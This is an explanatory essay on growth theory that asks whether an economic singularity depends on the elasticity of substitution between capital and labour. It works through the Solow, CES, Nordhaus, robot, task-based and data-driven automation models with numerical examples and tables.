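# Capital-Labour Substitution and Economic Singularity: Does the Elasticity Matter?

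## What are the elasticity of substitution and an economic singularity?

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ (sigma), measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when the relative cost of the two changes. An economic singularity is growth whose rate keeps rising without bound. Economists have used the elasticity since the 1930s, at first to explain how national income divides between workers and the owners of capital. Economists took up the idea of a singularity much later, from writers on computing such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. Several growth models combine the two ideas. In the best known, from Nordhaus (2021), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, growth accelerates without limit if σ is above one and machines keep improving.

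### Output, capital and labour

Growth theorists describe a whole economy with a production function, a rule that gives the output it can make from its inputs. The simplest version is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. Theorists nearly always make two assumptions about this function. Under constant returns to scale, doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Under diminishing returns, each machine added without more workers raises output by less than the one before, because fewer workers are available to run it.

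The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models with advanced automation, explains how competition ties pay to marginal product. If a firm pays a worker less than the worker adds, a rival will offer more; if the firm would have to pay more, it will let the worker go. So the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the rental price of a machine equals the marginal product of capital, and with constant returns to scale the two sets of payments add up to total output. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. In rich countries they have long been about two-thirds and one-third.

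A common rule of thumb for such economies is that output rises in proportion to the cube root of capital when labour is fixed. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by 26%, and doubling output requires eight times as many machines.

The standard account of how this affects long-run growth comes from *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), in which the economist Robert Solow added the assumption that a constant fraction of output, the saving rate s, goes into new capital. Suppose the workforce is fixed, the saving rate is 20%, and machines wear out at 5% a year. (Solow measured output net of wear and let the workforce grow, but the same reasoning applies.) While capital is scarce, investment exceeds wear and the stock grows. Wear rises in proportion to the stock, but output rises more slowly. Once the stock equals four years' output, investing 20% of output only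 replaces the machines that wear out, and growth stops. Doubling the saving rate to 40% eventually raises output by about 41%, and then growth stops again. In general, as Solow (1987) explains in *Growth Theory and After*, a country that saves more reaches a higher level of output, but the permanent growth rate of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress.

Technological progress can enter the production function in two places. Labour-augmenting technology, B, makes each worker do the work of more workers, and capital-augmenting technology, A, makes each machine do the work of more machines. Output becomes Y = F(AK, BL), where AK is effective capital. If B rises by 2% a year, roughly the pace Trammell and Korinek give for the developed world since the Industrial Revolution, the effective workforce grows by 2%, saving lets capital keep up, and output also grows by 2%, with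 both factor shares constant. This fits the historical record fairly well. A rise in A, by contrast, is equivalent to having more machines, so it has the same diminishing returns. The elasticity of substitution, σ, governs how quickly those returns diminish.

### The elasticity itself

John Hicks defined an elasticity of substitution in 1932, and Joan Robinson defined one in 1933. Economists soon saw that the two definitions agree when there are two inputs, constant returns and perfect competition (Knoblach and Stöckl, 2019, *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*). Robinson's definition, which is easier to picture, is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by one percent, with output held constant.

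Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If σ is 0.5, firms raise the number of machines per worker by about 5%. If σ is 1, they raise it by 10%, and if σ is 2, by about 20%.

The higher wage now raises the labour share, while firms' use of fewer workers per machine lowers it. At σ = 0.5 the wage effect is larger, and the labour share rises from 66.7% to about 67.7%. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel, and the share stays at 66.7%. At σ = 2 the switch to machines has the larger effect, and the share falls to about 64.5%.

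Growth theory mostly uses this calculation in reverse. Capital accumulates first, and prices adjust afterwards. If machines per worker rise by 1%, wages must rise by 1/σ percent relative to the cost of a machine before firms will employ all the available machines and workers. When the elasticity is low, the relative price of the scarce input therefore rises a lot. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. The same arithmetic applies to consumer goods, which Trammell and Korinek use as illustrations. Food and other goods are complements, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods are substitutes, so factory goods took a growing share of spending as they became plentiful.

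With only two inputs and constant returns, extra capital raises the marginal product of labour at any finite σ, so calling capital and labour "gross substitutes" doesn't mean that machines push wages down. When σ is above one, wages still rise, but total income rises faster, so labour's share of it shrinks.

### A formula with a constant elasticity

Nothing guarantees that σ is the same in an economy with few machines as in one with many. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow and colleagues introduced a production function in which it is, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function:

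Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1−a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here a is a number between zero and one that sets the weight of capital, and ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore corresponds to ρ = −1, and an elasticity of 2 to ρ = 0.5.

The formula has three special cases. As σ approaches zero, the inputs work in fixed proportions and output is the smaller of AK and BL. Like a left shoe without a right one, a machine with nobody to run it is useless. At σ = 1, where ρ is zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), and the cube-root rule is the version with a = 1/3. However much capital and labour there is, capital's share then equals a, which is largely why the function appeals to economists who want to match the steady shares of the past. With perfect substitutes, σ is infinite, ρ is 1, and output is a plain sum, aAK + (1−a)BL. Machines replace workers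 at a fixed rate, and firms buy whichever is cheaper.

The table shows how much σ matters once capital becomes abundant. Output, effective capital and effective labour all start at 1, a is one-third, and labour stays fixed.

| σ | Output with 10 times the capital | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Labour share with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 4.64 | 10 | 66.7% |
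| 2 | 2.96 | 16 | 126 | 6% |

At σ = 0.5, output has a ceiling of BL/(1−a), or 1.5, because the capital term in the formula, a/(AK), approaches zero as AK grows. Nearly all income then goes to labour, the scarce input. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but each doubling of capital adds the same 26% to output and takes twice as many new machines as the last. At σ = 2, output grows more and more nearly in proportion to capital. Knoblach and Stöckl state the general rule that, as capital grows without limit, its marginal product falls to zero when σ is one or less, but never drops below a positive floor when σ is greater than one. In the notation above, the floor is A·a^(σ/(σ−1)). For σ = 2 and A = 1, each extra machine therefore adds at least one-ninth of a unit of output, however many there already are.

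### Four growth paths

People who say growth will "take off" can mean several different things. The table below follows four economies that all start out growing at 2% a year. The first stays at 2%. The second jumps to 10% immediately after the start and stays there. In the third, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, doubling every ten years. In the fourth, the growth rate is proportional to the level of output.

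| Path | Growth at start | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 49 | Output in year 49 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.7 |
| Faster but steady exponential | 2%, then 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 134 |
| Growth rate rises exponentially | 2% | 8% | 32% | 60% | about 4,100 |
| Finite-time explosion | 2% | 3.3% | 10% | 100% | 50 (infinite in year 50) |

The bottom row has a definite date because the growth rate is proportional to output, so each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and infinitely many fit inside 50 years. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a formula for the date. If technology A grows at the rate A^φ, with φ (phi) positive, it passes every finite value by the time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting level. For most of the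 50 years, this explosive economy grows more slowly than the other accelerating one. In year 40, its growth rate is still less than a third of the other's.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. People have called both singularities. Aghion and colleagues read Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045 as Type I, while Vinge in 1993 seems to them to have meant Type II. Nordhaus uses the word for growth that rises without bound, and in practice dates the singularity from the year growth passes 20%. That would be about year 33 for the economy whose growth rate doubles every decade, and year 45 for the one that explodes. The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray named a "singularity condition" under which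 robots can profitably build more robots, but in the simplified version that Trammell and Korinek present, the result is exponential growth at a constant rate.

Infinite output and endless exponential growth are both physically impossible. In the 2020 version of their review, Trammell and Korinek suggest treating these paths as benchmarks that an economy might resemble until land, energy or some other input runs short.

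### Why one looks like a dividing line

If capital's marginal product has a floor, Solow's model can grow for ever without technological progress, provided the economy saves enough. Suppose each machine, however many there are, adds at least half its own cost to output each year. With a saving rate of 20%, investment adds at least 10% a year to the stock of machines and wear removes 5%, so the stock never stops growing. Solow had already found this in 1956, when one of his worked examples used a CES function with σ = 2 and output per head rose for ever if saving was high enough. If A also rises, the floor and the growth rate rise with it. With σ below one, output has a ceiling that only labour-augmenting progress or more workers can raise. These results seem to imply that a singularity requires σ to cross one, and that estimates of σ, most of which lie below one, show how far off it is.

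There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, the ceiling and the floor describe an economy with infinite capital, which no real economy has. In the CES example, ten times the capital raises output to 2.0 times its starting level when σ is 0.9 and 2.3 times when σ is 1.1, a small difference even though the two values lie on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. The ceiling at σ = 0.9 is 38 times the starting output, which would allow a very long boom. Second, σ is assumed to be constant for convenience. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that its true value may vary with the mix of capital and labour, or drift over time for unrelated reasons.

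A singularity also depends on what machines can do. Aghion and colleagues show that output can become infinite in finite time with σ at exactly one, provided machines take over enough of the tasks in production and research. But Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the rest.

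Solow opened his 1956 paper by warning that "crucial" assumptions, those on which a theory's conclusions depend sensitively, should be reasonably realistic. He was criticising an earlier growth theory, due to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which economies could easily tip into mass unemployment or chronic labour shortage. This instability came from assuming σ = 0, and it disappeared once Solow let firms vary their mix of machines and workers. Assuming that σ stays above one at every mix of inputs is crucial in the same sense. The open question is whether runaway growth depends on σ being above one, or whether that threshold mostly reflects how a convenient formula behaves at infinity.

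## What happens to growth when the elasticity is above one?

When σ is above one, capital's marginal product has a floor. Growth can continue forever only if that floor is high enough. Whether growth also speeds up depends on whether machines keep improving.

### Growth without better machines

Solow's 1956 example with σ = 2 uses the production function Y = (a√K + √L)², where a sets the weight of capital. Dividing by K gives Y/K = (a + √(L/K))². As capital grows relative to labour, L/K shrinks towards zero and output per unit of capital falls towards a². Solow measures output net of depreciation and assumes the workforce grows at a rate n, so output per head rises for ever if sa² is greater than n, where s is the saving rate. If sa² is smaller than n, output per head settles at a constant level, as it would with σ = 1.

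John Pitchford extended the analysis to other values of σ in a 1960 article, which Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky (2004) reprinted in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics*. For any σ above one, output per head grows for ever if the saving rate times the floor on the output-capital ratio exceeds the growth rate of the workforce. Growth in total output gradually slows towards the saving rate times the floor. A country that saves more therefore grows faster permanently, which can't happen in Solow's standard case.

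Pitchford also pointed out that knowing σ wouldn't settle which kind of economy we live in, because the floor depends on the weight of capital too. He didn't know that weight, but under the assumption that σ is constant, ordinary data are enough to work it out. Suppose capital earns a third of income, the capital stock equals three years' output, people save 25% of output, machines wear out at 5% a year and the workforce is fixed. The floor on the output-capital ratio is then

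(1/3) × (1/3)^(σ/(σ−1)).

The first 1/3 is today's output-capital ratio, and the second is capital's share of income, raised to a power that becomes very large as σ approaches one. Growth continues only if a quarter of the floor exceeds 5%, so the floor must be above 20%.

| σ | Floor on yearly output per unit of capital | Yearly investment at the floor, as a fraction of capital | Rise in machine productivity needed for endless growth |
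|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.14% | 0.03% | 146-fold |
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.9% | 5.4-fold |
| Infinite | 11.1% | 2.8% | 1.8-fold |

The condition fails in every row. At σ = 2, a machine in a very capital-rich economy produces 3.7% of its cost each year and loses 5% to wear, so growth would stop even if people saved everything. With perfect substitutes, the economy could grow forever if people saved more than 45% of output. Knoblach and Stöckl credit Solow and Pitchford with showing that growth can last without technological progress if σ is high enough. Such growth is possible, but no σ is high enough with these fairly ordinary numbers.

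Growth stops in this economy when the capital stock reaches five years' output, because investing a quarter of output is then only just enough to replace the capital that wears out. By then output has risen by 29% if σ is 1, by 32% if it is 1.25, by 37% if it is 2, and by 50% if machines are perfect substitutes for workers. So with today's machines, much better substitution would bring a modest one-off gain rather than a takeoff.

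As the last column of the table shows, better machines can take the economy past the threshold, because the floor rises in proportion to A, the productivity of machines. With perfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. In the example, that number starts at one-ninth and only a quarter of output goes into new machines, so machines wear out faster than they replace themselves. Replacement keeps pace with wear once A has risen 1.8-fold. If A rises by 10% a year, the economy crosses the threshold after about 6 years with perfect substitutes, 17 years at σ = 2 and 50 years at σ = 1.25. It eventually does so at any σ above one, provided machines keep improving.

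### Growth with steadily improving machines

Nordhaus builds that continuing improvement into his model. (He also examines consumers' choices, but in his analysis only substitution in production can produce a singularity.) Output is produced from information capital, his term for computers, software and related assets, and labour, which in this model includes all other inputs, such as buildings and ordinary machinery. People save a constant fraction s of output, which becomes new information capital, and a fraction δ of existing information capital wears out each year. The productivity of that capital, A, rises at a constant rate h, and no other technology improves.

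The derivation starts from growth accounting. Write α for capital's share of income, which under competition equals the percentage rise in output from 1% more effective capital. Output growth is then

g_Y = α(h + g_K) + (1 − α)n,

where g_K is the growth of the capital stock and n is the growth of labour. In the economy above, with α = 1/3, h = 10%, capital growing at 3.3% and a fixed workforce, output grows at 4.4% a year.

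How α changes depends on σ. In *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, de La Grandville and Solow (2016) give the standard rule that the faster-growing input gains income share if σ is above one and loses it if σ is below one. Here, effective capital grows faster than labour, so the rule produces three long-run outcomes.

If σ is below one, α falls towards zero. Better computers then matter less and less, and output eventually grows only as fast as labour. If σ equals one, α stays constant, and capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, n + αh/(1 − α), which is 5% in the example.

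If σ is above one, α rises towards one. Labour drops out of the calculation, and output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, where c is a constant. Since A grows at rate h and new capital comes from saving, growth tends to

g_Y = h + sY/K − δ.

With output equal to cAK, the ratio Y/K equals cA, so it also grows at rate h. The growth rate of output therefore includes a term, sY/K, that grows exponentially. Suppose each unit of capital now produces one unit of output a year. With h = 10%, s = 25% and δ = 5%, output grows at 30% a year. Seven years later A has doubled, so each unit of capital produces two units and output grows at 55% a year. After another seven years, it grows at 105%.

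Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a loop in which more capital leads to more output, which leads to more capital. With constant technology and a floor high enough to sustain the loop, this gives ordinary exponential growth. In Nordhaus's model, each round is faster than the last because this year's machines are better than last year's at producing output, and hence more machines. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

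The result surprised Nordhaus, so he checked it with a simulation. He set σ at 1.25 and h at 10% a year, with a constant workforce. This value of h is close to his figure for the United States, where the price of information-processing equipment had fallen by about 10% a year relative to other consumption over the preceding decade. In the simulation, growth rises slowly for several decades and passes 200% a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years.

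Even so, output never becomes infinite. Leaving out wear, and starting the clock when α is already close to one, the capital stock at time t is

K(t) = K₀ × exp[(sz₀/h)(e^(ht) − 1)],

where K₀ and z₀ are the starting values of the capital stock and the output-capital ratio. This is an exponential of an exponential, and it is enormous for large t, but it is finite for every t. In the terms of Aghion and colleagues, it is a Type I explosion. A finite-time explosion needs growth to rise with the level of output, and in this model the acceleration comes from A, which rises by 10% a year whether the economy is small or gigantic. The result would change if a bigger economy also improved its machines faster, for instance because machines did the research.

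### How long the acceleration takes

Nordhaus's long-run result holds for every σ above one, including 1.0001. The timing, however, depends heavily on how far above one σ is.

In a CES economy, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker (or per effective worker, if labour-augmenting technology also improves) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%, so an 80% share is a useful marker of rapid growth. If capital's share rises from a third to 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises eightfold, from 1:2 to 4:1, which requires effective capital per worker to rise by a factor of 8^(σ/(σ−1)).

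This factor is 64 (six doublings) at σ = 2, about 33,000 (15 doublings) at σ = 1.25, and about 10^19 (63 doublings) at σ = 1.05.

The next table converts these factors into years. The third column assumes that effective capital per worker grows at a steady 10%, as it would if machines improved at that rate but their number stayed the same. The last two columns come from simulating the example economy, with A rising at 10% a year, people saving 25% and machines wearing out at 5%. All growth rates are continuously compounded.

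| σ | Rise needed in effective capital per worker | Years at a steady 10% | Years with reinvestment | Year in which output growth passes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64-fold | 42 | 25 | 27 |
| 1.25 | about 33,000-fold | 104 | 55 | 50 |
| 1.05 | about 10^19-fold | 437 | 200 | 163 |

Reinvestment roughly halves the time to reach 20% growth, since capital accumulates faster as growth picks up. But lowering the elasticity from 1.25 to 1.05 still delays 20% growth by more than a century. Both values are above one, and many statistical estimates are too imprecise to distinguish them.

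Growth rates in year 50 also show no dramatic change as σ passes one. Output is then growing at about 3.5% a year if σ is 0.95, 5% if it is 1, 7% if it is 1.05, 20% if it is 1.25 and over 100% if it is 2. At that date, an economy with a σ of 1.05 has much more in common with one at 0.95 than with one at 2, although it is heading for a singularity and the economy at 0.95 is heading for stagnation. *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a different kind of model, where people also build up skills. In that model, a higher σ raises income per head, capital's share and the growth rate, whether σ is below or above one.

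The dates also depend on other assumptions, such as how fast machines improve. If they improve by 5% a year instead of 10%, growth at σ = 1.25 passes 20% in about year 118 rather than year 50. By then capital's share is well above 80%, so 20% growth doesn't always coincide with a capital share of 80%.

The starting share is a more awkward assumption. The example applies 10% progress to all capital, which earns a third of income, but warehouses and lorries improve far more slowly. In Nordhaus's figures, information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software, made up only about a tenth of US private fixed assets in 2012. If such capital earned 4% of all income, the ratio of its income to all other income would have to rise 96-fold for its share to reach 80%. At σ = 1.25, that takes 33 doublings of effective information capital, more than twice as many as before.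 But an economy that invested heavily in computing could accumulate this capital much faster than the example allows. The model can show that a singularity takes decades or centuries under given assumptions, but it can't reliably predict the year.

### Wages rise while labour's share vanishes

In Nordhaus's model, wages rise even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. In the simulation, wage growth reaches 200% a year by year 80.

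In the example with σ = 1.25, output is about 410 times its starting level by the time labour's share has fallen from 67% to 20%. Labour's share is then less than a third of what it was, but output has grown so much that the average wage is about 120 times its starting level. At σ = 2, labour's share falls to 20% much sooner, when output is only 11 times its starting level and the average wage has a little more than tripled.

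Under the CES formula, wages grow at 1/σ times the rate of output if the workforce and labour-augmenting technology stay the same. When output grows by 10%, wages grow by 8% if σ is 1.25, by 5% if it is 2 and by only 1% if it is 10. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, wages don't grow at all.

Trammell and Korinek explain the difference by comparing robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their earlier level once the economy has built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, each group can specialise in what it does relatively well, and total pay for the existing workers rises. Under perfect substitution, robots have no relative weaknesses, so workers have nothing to specialise in. An extra worker then adds as much output as a fixed number of machines, however many machines there already are.

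Wages can even fall if better robots draw capital away from the equipment workers use. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots alone produce some of the output and people using equipment produce the rest. As robots improve, owners shift capital from equipment to robots until both earn the same return, which leaves each worker with less equipment. If capital's share in the human sector is one-third, the wage rises only if labour-augmenting technology improves more than half as fast as the robots do. If robots improve by 10% a year, that technology must improve by more than 5% a year, well above the historical 2%. The earlier result that more effective capital raises wages applies to a two-input economy. Here, after owners have reallocated their capital, the economy as a whole behaves as if machines and workers were perfect substitutes, and better robots act partly like a loss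 of labour productivity.

An average wage also hides differences between workers. Nordhaus considers an economy in which information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but an imperfect one for skilled workers. Unskilled wages fall with the price of machines, while skilled wages rise rapidly. His historical parallel is the "lightning calculator", a person who could add several columns of figures at once. This skill was highly valued in the nineteenth century, but mechanical calculators later removed the demand for it. Pay could instead become more equal if computers replaced doctors and professors more easily than manual workers, because professionals would then move into manual work.

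The owners of capital end up with nearly all the income. When output equals cAK, one more unit of capital adds cA to output, and cA rises by 10% a year, so the return on capital rises without limit. People who own no capital fall ever further behind those who do, even while their own wages rise rapidly. In a 2017 draft of his article, Nordhaus remarks that the return on capital falls to zero as growth accelerates, but this doesn't fit his model.

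### Land and energy

All these results assume that the economy can double its output by doubling capital and labour. Solow noted that this assumption leaves out scarce resources such as land. Once capital has taken over labour's role, land or energy could become the input that limits growth.

Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource, which they call land for short, and assume an elasticity of one between land and everything else. Land's share of income is then constant. Let ᾱ be the combined share of capital and labour, so that land's share is 1 − ᾱ, and let g_A be the growth of technology, which in this model makes all inputs more productive together and not only machines. Output growth equals g_A plus ᾱ times the growth of the capital-labour bundle. When σ is above one, the bundle eventually consists almost entirely of capital, and capital grows at the same rate as output. So g_Y = g_A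 + ᾱg_Y, which rearranges to

g_Y = g_A/(1 − ᾱ).

Growth now settles at a constant rate, so by the strict definition there is no singularity, but the rate can still be very high. If land earns 5% of income, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technological progress. Before automation, when only capital accumulates and earns a third of income, the multiple is 1.5. Technological progress of 1% a year would therefore give growth of 1.5% before automation and 20% after it, which meets Nordhaus's practical threshold. If all progress went into machines, the multiple would be 19, so the 10% progress in his simulation would lead to growth of up to 190% a year.

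A fixed resource such as land is harder on wages. More machines still make workers scarcer relative to capital, but they also crowd the land, so additional capital and labour together produce less. If only machines improve, Trammell and Korinek find that wages keep rising only when ᾱ is greater than (σ − 1)/σ. With a land share of 5%, that means σ below 20. The cut-off falls quickly as the fixed input's share rises. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital and calculates its effect on wages before other forms of capital adjust. More AI capital lowers labour's share once σ between AI and labour exceeds one, but it lowers wages only once σ exceeds about 3.03. That threshold is 1 divided by 0.33, the share of ordinary physical capital, which is held fixed here as land is in the long run.

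It is optimistic to assume that land's share will still be 5% in the far future. That figure reflects an economy where resources are fairly plentiful, and it stays constant only because the model sets the elasticity between land and other inputs at exactly one. If that elasticity is below one, land's share rises towards 100% as machines multiply, and output growth eventually stalls. Trammell and Korinek accept this but think such a limit is a long way off. They put the resource share below 5%, with no clear upward trend, and note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface.

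An accelerating economy would quickly use up even a factor of 5,000. In the example with σ = 1.25 and 10% progress, output reaches 5,000 times its starting level in about year 64. If energy use rose in step with output, the economy would by then need all the sunlight reaching the ground. That is 14 years after growth passes 20%, so energy limits wouldn't prevent the practical version of a singularity, but they would prevent nearly all growth beyond it.

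Nordhaus replies that energy use doesn't have to rise in proportion to output. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150 kilowatts, while a modern desktop draws about 75 watts and performs far more operations, so energy use per operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. He argues that better use of materials and smaller devices could in principle cut resource needs as fast as production grows.

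By year 80, output in the example is about 250 million times its starting level, so even an economy using all the available sunlight would need to have cut energy use per unit of output about 50,000-fold. Computing has achieved far larger cuts, but heating a building or lifting a load has much less room for improvement because each physically requires a minimum amount of energy. Nordhaus's reply therefore works best for an economy that produces mostly computation, and growth could continue that way only if people accepted more computation in place of food, housing and transport.

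## Can growth explode when the elasticity is one or less?

Growth can explode in several models even when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is one or less. Nordhaus's model requires σ above one because it holds σ constant, so firms always find it equally easy or hard to replace workers with machines. In other models, this can change as robots become affordable, machines take over more tasks, or automated research improves technology. In those models, an economist could correctly measure σ at one or less today and still see growth take off later.

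### Robots that become worth building

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson wrote a working paper on growth in a world where machines can do any job, at a price. Trammell and Korinek build a simple model on this idea. Capital takes one of two forms. Equipment, such as lathes and lorries, needs workers, while robots replace them. Output is

Y = A(zK)^α × (L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α),

where A is general productivity, z is the fraction of capital that owners put into equipment, α is equipment's exponent, and θ is the labour that one unit of capital supplies as a robot. While robots are too expensive, z is 1, the robot term drops out, and the formula is ordinary Cobb-Douglas with σ equal to one.

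Owners start to build robots when a unit of capital earns more as a robot than as equipment. That happens once capital per worker passes

K/L = (1/θ) × α/(1−α).

Suppose the average worker produces $100,000 a year with $300,000 of equipment, and α is one-third. The equipment earns $33,333 a year, or 11.1% of its cost, and the worker earns $66,667. A robot that replaces one worker would also earn $66,667, which is 11.1% of $600,000. If such robots wear out no faster than other capital, owners will build them if they cost less than $600,000 each, but not if they cost more. Once owners start building them, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin. The elasticity jumps directly from one to infinity, so nobody could predict the change from earlier measurements.

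Robots can become worth building even if their price never falls. If ordinary technological progress raises wages and capital per worker by 2% a year while the price of a robot stays the same, a $1.2 million robot becomes worth building after 35 years and a $12 million robot after 150. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all human work at some cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

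Growth doesn't take off as soon as robots become profitable, though. At that point, an extra unit of capital adds 11.1% of its cost to output each year, which is too little for saving alone to sustain growth at the saving and depreciation rates assumed in the previous section. If robots never improve and general productivity rises by 1.33% a year, which is enough for 2% growth before robots arrive, growth takes about 160 years to pass 20%. If the labour that a robot supplies also rises by 10% a year, it takes about 23 years. In that case, wages fall by 2% a year, because wage growth equals the growth rate of A minus α times the growth rate of θ. In both cases, the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date, so both are Type I explosions.

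The model makes the strong assumption that one machine can do everything a worker does, but real machines have taken over only some tasks.

### Tasks that machines can't yet do

Task models, which go back to a 1998 article by Joseph Zeira, treat production as a long list of tasks. Within an automated task, machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Different tasks, however, are poor substitutes for each other. For example, a hospital with unlimited X-ray images still needs nurses. The cross-task elasticity, σ_task, is therefore below one. If the list of automated tasks stays fixed and capital is abundant, the elasticity between capital and labour in the whole economy equals σ_task, so it is below one too.

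Trammell and Korinek present a version based on the work of Aghion and colleagues. All tasks matter equally, one machine does as much of an automated task as one worker, and machines can do a fraction b of all tasks. When capital is abundant, owners spread it evenly over the automated tasks and workers move to the rest. Output is then

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ_task.

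Because ρ is negative, the capital term shrinks to nothing as K grows. Output approaches a cap of

L/(1−b)^(1/(1−σ_task)).

The table gives this cap as a multiple of what the same workers would produce without machines.

| Fraction of tasks automated | Cap if σ_task is 0.5 | Cap if σ_task is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 18 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 316 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 5,623 |
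| 100% | none | none |

The cap on output disappears only when machines can do every task. The economy then becomes the perfect-substitutes economy of the previous section, where growth speeds up for as long as machines keep improving. If even one task in a thousand still needs people, output stays capped however many machines there are.

But the caps are high, and they rise steeply as automation approaches 100%. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the cap 100-fold if σ_task is 0.5 and 18-fold if it is 0.2. An economy that made this step in 15 years could average growth of around 20% a year or more, if it could build machines fast enough. Growth could therefore pass Nordhaus's practical threshold of 20% without full automation, although a strict singularity requires it.

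The cap rises faster when machines take over the remaining tasks more quickly. If they take over a fraction x of those tasks each year, the cap grows at the rate x/(1−σ_task). With σ_task at 0.5 and x at 1%, that is 2% a year, indefinitely. Automation at a steady pace produces steady growth, much like that of the past century. Growth accelerates only if the pace of automation increases or machines take over the last tasks.

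Until then, automation acts like labour-augmenting technology. Each time the number of tasks left to workers halves, twice as many workers are available for each, while capital is spread across more tasks. Wages rise as a result.

The cap does not apply while there are too few machines to do all the tasks they are able to do. This happens when capital per automatable task falls below labour per remaining task, and people then work alongside machines on the same tasks. Capital and labour are then perfect substitutes at the margin, even though some tasks still need people. In this model, with nine machines per worker, this happens once b exceeds 90%. If b then stops rising, the economy eventually builds enough machines and the cap applies again. But Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed in 2024 that if automation permanently outpaces the supply of machines, growth continues as it does with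 perfect substitutes. In their calibration, where b reaches 100% at a definite date, wages first rise and then fall to a low level. Trammell and Korinek caution that the level at which wages would settle can't be determined from existing data.

One objection to this approach is that economies keep inventing tasks. Nobody was a web developer in 1950, so full automation might stay just as far off even as machines improve. Trammell and Korinek accept that a fixed list of tasks can make full automation look closer than it is. They reply that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and that machines with all of those abilities could also do any new task. This seems right, but it doesn't establish when machines would have all of them.

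### Data as a by-product of work

So far the fraction of automated tasks has come from outside the model. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) makes it depend on what the economy produces. Within each task, people and machines are again perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the stock of data about that task and η is between zero and one, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. Data never wears out, and carrying out a task adds to D whether a person or a machine does it. Workers therefore generate data that makes the machines that could replace them more productive.

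With a fixed stock of capital, and with data useful only for the task that produced it, the economy approaches full automation whenever σ_task is no higher than 1/η. If η is 0.5, this holds for any σ_task up to 2. Complementarity between tasks caused the cap in the previous model, but here it increases automation. If machines stopped spreading after taking over 80% of tasks, they would keep improving at those tasks. The output of those tasks would become abundant, and the rental price of a machine would fall towards zero relative to the wage. Meanwhile, the other 20% of tasks would keep generating data. Eventually, using a machine for the next task would be cheaper than using a worker.

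When σ_task is above 1/η, the economy can stop short of full automation. Firms concentrate production on the tasks where machines already have plenty of data, which generates still more data on those tasks, and people may keep doing the others indefinitely. But if data from each task helps with some other tasks, and a chain of such links connects the whole economy, full automation follows at any σ_task.

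It comes slowly, however. With a fixed capital stock, the share of tasks that people do shrinks according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share halved between year 10 and year 20, for example, the next halving might take until year 40 and the one after that until year 80.

In the paper's Proposition 7, output becomes infinite in finite time once people can save and add to the capital stock. This holds even if tasks are strongly complementary, returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly. Farboodi and colleagues point out that, unlike in Nordhaus's result, capital and labour needn't be gross substitutes at any point.

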